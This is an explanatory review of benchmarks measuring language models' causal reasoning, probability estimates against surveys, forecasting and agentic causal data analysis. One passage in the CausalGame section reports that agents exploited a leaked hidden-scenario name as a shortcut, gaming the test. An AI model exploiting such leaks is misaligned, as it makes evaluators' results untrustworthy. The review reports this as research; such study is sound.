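An answer counted as correct only if it changed everything that should change and nothing else. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers, and three expert raters largely agreed with its grades. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, with reasoning enabled where available. Gemma 27B, a much smaller open model, scored 48.5%, and Llama 3 8B 33.6%. The models were especially prone to changing events that the intervention doesn't affect.

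Some of the official answers are debatable. In one scenario, a gymnast holds a strenuous position on the rings for four seconds and lands her dismount cleanly, and the task is to describe what would have happened if she had held it for three minutes. Gemini wrote that she succeeded and amazed the crowd. In the official answer, she tears a muscle and collapses because no human could hold the position that long, even though the task states that she did.

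A more general problem is that a request to rewrite a story "had the alloy not fractured" leaves unclear whether the causes of the fracture should stay the same. In the original, a high carbon content made the steel brittle. Claude lowered the carbon content, which many people might also do to keep the story plausible. Under Pearl's definition, the steel should stay brittle but not fracture. Raghavan and colleagues argue that the models didn't misread the task, because three phrasings gave almost the same scores, but none of them included an instruction to leave earlier events unchanged. Adding that instruction would show how many failures come from the wording. The test shows that models often don't make the minimal change by default, which matters to anyone who asks for a counterfactual in ordinary language, but it doesn't show that they can't make it.

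### Locating the error

These tests differ in what they give the model, and so in the errors they can reveal:

| Test | The model gets | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | A story with percentages | Finding a formula, arithmetic, familiar wording |
| Caliper | The same, without the names | The change in score reflects wording, or lost information |
| Corr2Cause | Correlations between letters | Inferring the graph |
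| Stories by Yamin and colleagues | A text that states every link | Reading the graph, familiar wording |
| Collider tasks | A graph without numbers | Using the graph consistently |
| CoBe | A story and a change | Tracing the effects, knowing what to hold fixed |

None of them isolates the choice of formula, step 2 of the freckles question. CLEAR, a benchmark from 2024, comes closer. It provides the graph and sets tasks such as finding any set of variables that meets the back-door criterion, so the model has no story to interpret and no arithmetic to do. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) used 126 CLEAR questions that can have several right answers. On the first attempt, Qwen2.5 32B got 47% right and Mistral NeMo 12B got 22%. These models make many causal errors that don't come from arithmetic or misleading wording, though both date from 2024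 and neither is a reasoning model.

A common remedy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. With eight samples, this raised Qwen's score only to 49%. Voting fails here because the correct votes are split among several valid answers. If 60% of a model's answers are valid but divide equally among four sets, each set gets 15% of the votes, and a single wrong answer with 40% wins. Taking more samples makes that outcome more likely.

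Vaidya and colleagues therefore have the model set out its work in six parts, including the graph, the set of variables and the result. Their program, CALVER, checks each part and picks the answer that passes the most checks. Qwen's score rose to 62%. Over 1,111 groups of samples, CALVER picked a right answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting, the model's own confidence, a trained scoring model and another language model as judge. When CALVER checked only the format, its success rate fell to 23.5%.

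The program that picked the answers applied the same causal test as the program that marked them, so it unsurprisingly did better than voting. The models often produced a valid answer among the eight but couldn't pick it out, which is the more informative result. Anyone who has the graph can also have a program solve the question directly and use the language model only to read the text.

Vaidya and colleagues tried that on descriptions of small graphs, counting only the 153 questions for which both methods could run. When a program solved the question, accuracy was 93% if the text named each arrow, 97% if it described the mechanisms, and 84% if it was a natural story with distracting details. Checking the models' own answers gave 84%, 82% and 86% on the same three kinds of text. The models rarely recovered every arrow of the graph from the stories. A wrong arrow often doesn't change the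 answer, but a single missing confounder can reverse it.

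## Comparing models' probabilities with population data and real events

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt supplied the probabilities or the researchers made them up. Someone who asks a chatbot about their risk of diabetes doesn't supply a table or graph, so the model has to estimate how common diabetes is among people like them. Researchers can check such answers against surveys of real populations, or against events that had not yet happened when the model gave its probability.

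*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compares models' probabilities with ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, jobs, household finances, politics and arrests. In its opening example, a tired 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 asks for her baseline chance of having diabetes. Of the benchmark's 169 tasks, 75 condition on one variable, as in diabetes by age group or party affiliation by income. The other 94 have yes/no outcomes and condition on two to five variables, as in diabetes by age, sex and income.

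### Two ways of asking

The first way is to ask about a person, for example "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", with yes and no as lettered options. Plečko and colleagues rescale the letters' next-token probabilities to add up to 1, and average over different orders of the options because models tend to favour certain positions.

The second way is to ask for the probability that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The model gets 22 lettered options: 0%, twenty intervals of five percentage points, and 100%. Its answer is the midpoint of the interval whose letter has the highest next-token probability.

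A model can treat a question about "a person" as a request for its best guess, as with the earlier request to name one travel destination. If most 16-year-olds have never tried marijuana, it should then put nearly all its probability on "no". *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) makes the same point about medicine in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The second way of asking is therefore the better test of a model's knowledge.

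### What a score of zero means

To score a task, Plečko and colleagues measure how far the model's distribution is from the survey's in each group, and average over the groups in proportion to their size. With D for this average distance,

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(baseline), 0)

One baseline gives every answer the same probability. Tasks with several conditions also have a second baseline, which answers 0% if the outcome is true of at most half the population and 100% otherwise. Whichever baseline is closer to the data defines a score of 0. A score of 100 is meant for a model whose distance from the survey is no larger than the survey's sampling error.

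The zero point is harder to beat than it sounds. Suppose half of a population is young, with a diabetes rate of 4%, and half is old, with a rate of 20%. The always-0% baseline is off by 12 points on average, so it sets the zero:

| Answer for the young | Answer for the old | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12 points | 0 |
| 12% | 12% | 8 points | 33 |
| 10% | 26% | 6 points | 50 |
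| 16% | 32% | 12 points | 0 |

The second row uses the overall average for everyone and scores 33, even though it doesn't distinguish young from old. The last row has exactly the right gap between the two groups but scores 0 because both figures are too high. A model that has learned both rates exactly but answers "Does this person have diabetes?" with its best guess belongs in the first row.

### The results

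The best open-weight models averaged 22 on tasks with one condition and 17 on tasks with several when asked about a person, but 41 and 33 when asked for a probability. Much of their apparent lack of knowledge therefore came from how the questions were asked.

But 41 is still low. Plečko and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, on 63 of the tasks with several conditions, and both beat the open-weight models. Giving every group the overall average would have scored 46, and the researchers write that if 46 were the zero point, all the models would have scored close to 0.

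That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the baseline takes the overall rate from the survey, while a model has to estimate it. A model could capture much of how diabetes varies with age and still do worse than the baseline because its overall rate is wrong. For the woman in the example, it makes no difference whether the error is in the overall rate or in the differences between groups. But an analyst who has the overall rate from another source could correct it and keep the model's differences between groups, so it would help to know how much of the error came from each.

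Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models "do not contain knowledge on *observational* distributions". This claim is stronger than their results support, since the models beat the original baselines on average. The models they tested are also now old. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, and most of the open-weight models had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The models did best on arrests, the census, college degrees by sex, and the sex and race of people in different occupations. For three of these four datasets, the agencies publish the tables that the questions came from. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that two of the models had memorised the questions and found none, but a model's training data could have included a table of occupations without including any questions about it.

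Web search did not raise scores in the one test of it. Plečko and colleagues took 11 tasks on which GPT-4.1 had scored 0 and let it search for each answer, and it scored 0 on all 11 again. Eight of these tasks were about marijuana. Roughly half of American adults have tried it, so a baseline that always answers 50% is close to the true rate in many groups, and a model scores 0 unless it comes closer than the baseline. Search may have improved the answers without lifting any score above 0.

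The same floor makes it harder to judge an attempt to teach the models the distributions. Plečko and colleagues drew 2,500 people from the drug survey and had another model write a short story about each, such as Ethan, a 22-year-old bookshop worker who has never tried drugs. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. When asked for probabilities, Llama improved on six of the ten tasks with one condition and Mistral on three. On the 33 tasks with several conditions, both models scored 0 before and after training. Training on a health survey gave mixed results.

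Even a perfect learner would have had trouble with some of these tasks. Splitting 2,500 people by five age bands, four levels of education and sex leaves an average of about 62 in each group, so an estimate of a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The stories also never state a rate, so the model would have to work one out from hundreds of stories about individual people, which next-token training doesn't directly reward.

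### More conditions, same scores

Plečko and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare two views. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that AI has found a general way to learn distributions, while Stone's rate implies that the data needed grow very quickly with the number of conditions. If Stone's rate limits language models, their scores should fall as conditions are added.

Scores showed no clear decline between two and five conditions. Plečko and colleagues suggest that they had too few tasks with each number of conditions to detect one. Scores were 5 to 8 points higher with a single condition, but those tasks came from more datasets and didn't all have yes/no outcomes, so the difference could have other causes.

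We also have less reason to expect a decline than the contest suggests. Stone's rate describes the functions that are hardest to estimate, and diabetes risk probably isn't one of them. It rises fairly steadily with age and falls with income, so a model that has learned these two trends can estimate the risk for any combination reasonably well. The researchers relied on similar regularities. With several conditions, many groups in the surveys were too small to give reliable rates by counting, so they used a machine-learning program to estimate the "true" rates by pooling similar people.

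### From wrong frequencies to wrong effects

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what one can infer from a correct observational distribution without causal assumptions. Plečko and colleagues add that correct assumptions aren't enough without the correct distribution. If a model's distribution differs from the true one, they write, nobody can guarantee that its answers about interventions or counterfactuals are correct.

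This is true but doesn't show how wrong the answers will be. In the kidney data, adjusting for stone size puts treatment A about 5.4 points ahead of treatment B. If a model's four subgroup success rates are each within 3 points of the true rates and it uses the correct mix of stone sizes, its estimate of the difference can be off by up to 6 points, just enough to reverse the ranking. If all four rates are 10 points too low, the estimate is exactly right. So errors that shift every rate equally can ruin a model's benchmark score but may not affect its estimate of an effect, while much smaller errors in opposite directions can reverse that estimate.

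Weighting is more sensitive to small errors. If 2% of a group gets a treatment, each treated patient represents 50 people. If a model estimates the share at 4%, it is off by only two percentage points, but each treated patient's weight falls to 25, half the correct value.

The argument matters most if the model has to supply all the numbers from memory. An analyst with a dataset can compute the conditionals from it and ask the model only which variables to adjust for. A model may also be able to report an effect because its training data included a trial that measured it, even if it can't supply any of the conditional distributions behind it. Plečko and colleagues question recent work that uses language models to make randomised experiments more efficient. But because these experiments assign treatment at random, bad predictions need not bias the estimate if the analyst uses them only to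 reduce noise, though they do make it less precise. The benchmark didn't test any causal estimates, so it is still unknown how much the models' errors would distort them.

### Newer comparisons with surveys

*Population Fidelity* (2026) separates the two kinds of error that Plečko and colleagues' score combines. It compares the models with a baseline that gives every group the average of all the groups in the survey. In 134 of 164 comparisons, the models captured some of the differences between groups, which the baseline can't do. But their figures were so far off in other ways that the models were more accurate than the baseline in only seven.

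*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models invent survey respondents from Colorado and Mississippi. Both models reproduced the broad contrast between the states, with Coloradans healthier, richer and more educated, and slightly exaggerated how healthy they are. Both also clearly underestimated the share of people without health insurance.

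The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real data was between 0.022 and 0.046. This measure is a symmetric relative of KL divergence and is never above 1. Even values this small can reflect errors that would matter to anyone planning clinics. For a yes/no question, an estimate of 70% when the true share is 50% gives a divergence of only 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the base of the logarithm.

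### A near tie with professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments give a much better impression of current systems. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions about coming events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It compares the two teams by the probabilities they gave to whatever then happened:

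score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each contest. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots would give an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

| | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
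| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The difference in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring.

Part of the bot team's performance comes from combining forecasts. The team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, and its forecast on a yes/no question is the median of theirs. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowers the score, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

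Search also improves forecasts, because a model's training data doesn't include last week's news. In a live test of one forecasting system, the AIA Forecaster, squared error was 3.6 times as large without the search tool as with it. The choice of search service seems to matter little. More reasoning also helps. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting.

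The type of question may also matter. The spring bot team scored −2.5 on yes/no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numerical ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so these figures are very rough.

Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

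Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems on ForecastBench rely on market prices. The objection has some merit, because a bot can score well by copying a good price without estimating anything. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by the summer.

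### What a tie can hide

A survey can show that a model gave a probability of 40% where the true figure was 30%, but a forecasting contest has only one outcome per question. Suppose the true probability is 30% on every question, the professionals always forecast 30% and the bots always forecast 40%. The bots would lose by an average of 2.2 points per question, but over 99 questions, the number in the spring contest, the standard error of that average would be about 2.0 points. A contest of this size could therefore easily miss an error of ten percentage points on every question.

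The contests also compare bots with people, while Plečko and colleagues compare models with the data. Nobody has published how well professional forecasters estimate diabetes rates by age, sex and income, and they might do worse than always guessing the average too. So the near tie between bots and forecasters doesn't contradict the models' poor survey results. The bots may also have done better because they had newer models, more reasoning and access to the news.

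The Metaculus contests consist of yes/no, numerical and multiple-choice questions about what will happen, not about the probability of one event given another that may never occur. An organiser could ask how likely a recession is if the central bank cuts interest rates and how likely it is if it doesn't, but only one of the two answers could be scored. If the condition comes true one time in ten, the organiser would need 1,000 questions to get 100 scores.

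Even a perfect record on such questions would show only that a model can estimate how likely an outcome is after an event is observed, not how an intervention would change that likelihood. For example, central banks cut interest rates when they expect trouble, so a recession may well be more likely after a cut even if cuts prevent recessions.

### Before and after a medical test

In medicine, models' probability estimates can be compared with both clinicians' estimates and published data. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reused five primary-care cases that an earlier study had given to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each case, respondents estimate the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The reference ranges come from reviews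 of the medical literature. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and compared them with earlier answers from GPT-4.

The practitioners are a weak baseline because their estimates were far too high. In the original study, published in 2021, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, while the literature supported 3% to 9%. For heart disease after a positive stress test, their median estimate was 70%, compared with 2% to 11% in the literature.

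The reasoning model did about as well as GPT-4, except on the stress test, where its answers came closer to the reference range than those of GPT-4 or the practitioners. This is only modest support for the word "superhuman" in the paper's title, and the paper's stronger evidence comes from other tasks. The comparison also fits the experiments on updating, because these cases don't state how common the disease is or how accurate the test is, so the model has to supply both figures itself.

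A model also has to identify a disease as a possibility before it can estimate its probability. Arya Rao and colleagues tested models on cases presented in stages. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete but had difficulty listing the possibilities at the start. A disease missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that the researchers had switched off reasoning and web search.

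Reasoning models may have less difficulty early in a case. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1, the successor to o1-preview, the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. From the triage notes alone, its list of up to five diagnoses included the right one or something very close in 66% of cases, compared with 54% and 48% for two experienced physicians. By admission, when everyone had more information, the figures were 80% for o1 and 76% and 68% for the physicians. These figures measure whether the right disease was on the list, but a doctor deciding whether to order a risky test would also need to know how likely that disease was.

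## Tests of causal data analysis and experimentation by AI agents

The causal questions in the earlier tests came with a graph, a story or a few percentages, but an analyst more often gets a file with dozens of columns. To use such a file to find out whether an operation works, an AI agent (here, a language model that can run code or experiments) has to choose which columns to adjust for, compute the estimate, state how uncertain it is, and decline if the question can't be answered from the data. Code makes the computation easy but helps much less with the other steps. Agents that can run their own experiments often find a design that works without learning why.

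### Taking away the hints

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated 75 datasets of more than 500 records each for the CausalPitfalls benchmark. The datasets cover 15 problems that often mislead analysts, including Simpson's paradox, colliders and effects that differ between populations. The questions come in five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level for Simpson's paradox, the prompt includes the name of the confounder and instructions to adjust for it and report 95% confidence intervals. At the hardest level, the prompt includes only the question of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

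Ten models answered directly from the raw data, and again by writing code and interpreting its output. Six of them got the following percentages of the available marks:

| | All questions, direct | All questions, code | Hardest, direct | Hardest, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 17.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
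| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Across the ten models, code helped most with questions about whether an effect carries over to other populations, times or settings, raising scores by about 14 points on average. GPT-4.1 gained most on Simpson's paradox and colliders, rising from 17% to 47%. A program can split 500 records by age without miscounting. On counterfactual questions, GPT-4.1 rose only from 7% to 12%. o4-mini's score on identifying which variable causes which fell from 37% to 27%. The two small models did worse with code because their programs often failed to run. One attempt at debugging brought them back to about their scores without code.

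GPT-4o marked the answers against a rubric. To check its marking, three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. Random differences of that size largely cancel out over 75 questions, but consistent leniency or harshness would not. The 11% figure can't distinguish the two because it is an average of absolute differences.

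The rubric may also exaggerate the effect of removing hints. For Simpson's paradox, an answer gets full marks only if it acknowledges the confounder and says that the overall rate is misleading. A model that adjusted for age and correctly answered that the drug is harmful would lose marks if it didn't mention the adjustment, even though the hardest question doesn't ask for an explanation.

### HealthPlus and UltraSugar

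Du and colleagues also simulated data on a drink and people's health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. They varied the drink's name and whether it was really good or bad for people, then asked three models for a conclusion:

| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
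| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini followed the name. Claude called the drink beneficial every time, ignoring both the name and the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases, no better than a coin flip. A drink's name can be reasonable evidence when there is little data, but here GPT-4o and Gemini gave it more weight than a whole dataset. The test used one scenario and old models, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

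The models also mistook noise for effects. Du and colleagues gave them real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, and every model either attributed women's lower success rate to gender bias or brought up Simpson's paradox. The data supported neither explanation. A proper analysis found no significant difference between men and women within any discipline, and women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines.

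### Repeating published studies

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, used 139 real datasets from political science papers and three textbooks. They gave GPT-5.3, with reasoning and code, 174 causal questions about them. The model had to specify a research design as well as an estimate. It could choose a randomised trial or one of four designs for data without random assignment:

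- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost.
- An instrument, like the treatment assignment in the freckles question, affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- Adjustment for measured confounders is the method from the kidney example.

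| Design | Questions | Right design | Everything right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrument | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| All, including one trial | 174 | 81% | 38% | 13.5% |

To get "everything right", an agent must identify the correct treatment, outcome, controls and type of effect, plus details such as the cutoff or the instrument. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in automated causal analysis is getting such details right, rather than computation.

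The 38% is somewhat too low. In 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the first name for the same quantity. If those 28 answers had no other mistakes, counting them as correct would raise the overall figure to 54%.

Another 24 failures come from a single study of home visits to young children, which GPT-5.3 misclassified as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. But the original programme was a randomised trial, and versions of its data used to test adjustment methods usually leave out part of the treated group. The model may have identified the original trial but failed to identify that this dataset needed adjustment.

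Other errors are harder to excuse, such as the 42 cases in which the model left out controls that the design needs. In a study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's views on gender roles, the model adjusted for measured variables and missed the instrument, which was the sex of the next-younger sibling. Parents can't choose that sibling's sex, but the share of sisters may depend on when they decided to stop having children. A program can't identify such an instrument just by searching the columns of a dataset, because the instrument's validity depends on a fact about families.

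The estimates were better than the specifications, with 83% falling within the 95% interval of the reference answer and only two of the 174 showing a significant effect in the wrong direction. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because omitting a control does little damage if it is a weak confounder. The agents may also have remembered some of the results, since the studies are published. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a way to rule out memory. Its test data come from a famous job-training study, in which an experiment found a $1,794 rise in earnings. The researchers renamed the columns, resampled the records and shifted the outcomes of the trained workers, so an agent that repeated the published figure would be wrong.

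### When the data have no answer

An agent should say so if a hidden confounder could explain everything in its data, and *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives credit for this. It uses 953 generated scenes, each with a causal model, a story that describes the model's graph, and a table of data. In many scenes, the table replaces an important variable with several noisy measurements of it. For some questions, the graph doesn't determine the effect, and the only correct answer is to abstain. Abstaining when the graph does determine the effect counts as a mistake.

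Twelve agents took two exams, one of 100 realistic tasks and one of 200 harder ones, and repeated each exam three times. All of them recovered the causal graph from the task's story almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how well they judged whether the graph was enough to determine the effect. On questions with a right-or-wrong answer, including those where the right answer was to abstain, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% on the realistic exam and 90% on the hard one. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, passed 59% and 47%. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

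The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when it couldn't, usually on the grounds that there was an instrument. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and the hidden permeability of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but it only shows the effect of irrigation on farms where the subsidy changes the decision. The freckles question had a single answer because its solution assumed that the drugs affect everyone alike. Without such an assumption, the average effect across all farms could take a range of values. An economist might still report the instrument's estimate and explain which farms it applies to, so an agent that fails this test could still give useful advice, but it would be wrong to present the estimate as the average for all farms.

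Every agent's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was in the right place but too narrow. Intervals half as wide as they should be contain the true value only about 67% of the time. Noisy measurements hurt the agents' estimates much more than their decisions about what could be estimated. GPT-6 Astra came first on the realistic exam but fourth on the hard one, mainly because of its intervals. Tool and code failures were the rarest kind, so better software would not have changed the results much.

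Models can also drop caveats when they summarise results. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* describes a study by Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues, who found causal language in 46% of the social science articles they reviewed. They also had five language models each summarise 100 such articles. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), reports that the summaries could drop hedges and add causal claims where the article described only an association. Asking the models to be cautious reduced the problem. The models didn't analyse any data, so the study covers only how they report results.

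### Four objects and a machine

An agent that can run experiments doesn't have to rely on such assumptions. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared six language models with adults on a small puzzle. Two of four objects are "nexioms", which can switch on a machine. Under the OR rule, either one is enough, and under the AND rule, the machine needs both. The player tests any combinations they like, then names the nexioms and the rule. The numbers who got both right were:

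| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The AND rule is harder because a single success has more possible explanations. If objects 1 and 2 together switch on the machine, either one might be enough by itself, so the player also has to test them separately.

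Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the top humans on the AND rule, but no model could have beaten that group because they define it as the participants with perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and in the AND games it solved, it needed slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). The puzzle is easy for a patient player, though, because there are only 15 combinations to try and no noise.

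Adults did worse when they couldn't see the results of their own tests. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who experimented freely identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests and 12% of those who proposed tests but then saw the results of another person's tests.

### Good predictions from a wrong graph

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a larger puzzle, in which a hidden causal model links several properties of a crystal, such as its temperature and radiation, to its frequency. The agent gets earlier measurements and can change the properties of one crystal. It then has to predict the frequency of another crystal and write down the causal graph and the equation for the frequency.

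With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs scored only 0.47 out of 1 for their arrows. When it could also experiment, the arrow score rose to 0.80, while its predictions were right 80% of the time. Predicting the second crystal's frequency is a question about association, because nobody intervenes on that crystal and the agent can see all its other properties. A regression on those properties can therefore predict the frequency without using the directions of the arrows. Asking the agent to predict the frequency after a change to the second crystal would have better tested whether it needed the graph.

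Many agents stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the experiments unused, and failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. When the agent had to check its hypothesis against the data once before answering, accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%.

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) directly tests predictions under new interventions. The model gets the results of several interventions on a set of on/off variables and has to write a formula, such as "C is on if A is on and B is off", for each variable that isn't a starting input. A program then runs the formulas on interventions the model hasn't seen. When the order of the variables was hidden, GPT-5.4 found most of the causes (an arrow score of 0.89), but it found exactly the right causes for every variable in only 28% of problems. Its formulas fitted all the given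 data in 63% of problems, and in 29% of problems they also predicted every new result.

The models had no tools and didn't choose the experiments. Two conventional search programs got every new result right in 54% and 62% of the same problems, so an agent that could write such a program would probably do much better than the models did. Choosing an experiment doesn't seem to be the main difficulty here. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84% of problems when Batzoglou gave it a working set of formulas and asked for a different set that also fitted the data and an intervention that would distinguish the two.

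### Designs that work for unknown reasons

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones. Each agent divides protection among seven components, tests up to 200 drones in as many as ten batches, and submits a final design, which then flies as a fleet of 1,000. The agent sees damage only on drones that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that attract the enemy, so most surviving drones have damaged antennas. An agent that concludes that antennas are too weak will strengthen them and lose more drones.

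Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 78% to 85% for optimal designs and 52% for random ones. Removing the bias from seeing only survivors raised the agents' average rate from 63.8% to 72.5%. More reasoning made no consistent difference, as GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest.

The optimum is a demanding standard because the researchers calculated it from the hidden causal model. An agent that splits its 200 drones evenly tests 20 per batch, and a survival rate of 70% measured on 20 drones has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even a perfect reasoner could easily mistake a mediocre design for a good one. A good statistician's result with the same 200 drones would be a useful comparison.

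The agents' explanations are better evidence about whether they found the cause. The language models that graded the reports gave any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions, though they agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. The agents' designs also suggest a lack of causal understanding. In about 10% of the sessions with the antenna problem, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with the right antenna before drifting back to stronger ones. An agent that understood why a weak antenna helped would have had a reason to keep it.

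An early version of the simulator leaked the name of the hidden scenario, which gave some agents a shortcut that didn't involve drones. Agents from 13 models repeated the name in their reports in 20% to 62% of trials, and access to it raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these tests and uses the strongest models. In it, agents must repair simulated greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards whose output has fallen. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments of 400 units each. The controls that matter are chosen at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. To pass, a fix must achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and the agent must also explain the cause.

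GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of systems, and in 43% it both found a fix and correctly explained the cause. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% of systems and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Across all models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but only about half of their runs tried a fix that worked. The remaining runs mostly lacked the right dose or a second control.

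A very simple program did almost as well at finding fixes. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the output in one batch of data, tests them in that order, and repairs 51% of the systems. It uses correlation only to choose the order and relies on the experiments to identify causes. It explains the mechanism poorly, and the best agents do better at this. In another comparison, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) found that a standard algorithm for learning graphs scored 42.7% on the direction of arrows, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. A random graph scored 23.6%. Access to statistical tools often made the language models abstain more instead of running useful experiments. Deb and colleagues describe their results as a first calibration of the benchmark, partly because a random graph scores so well.

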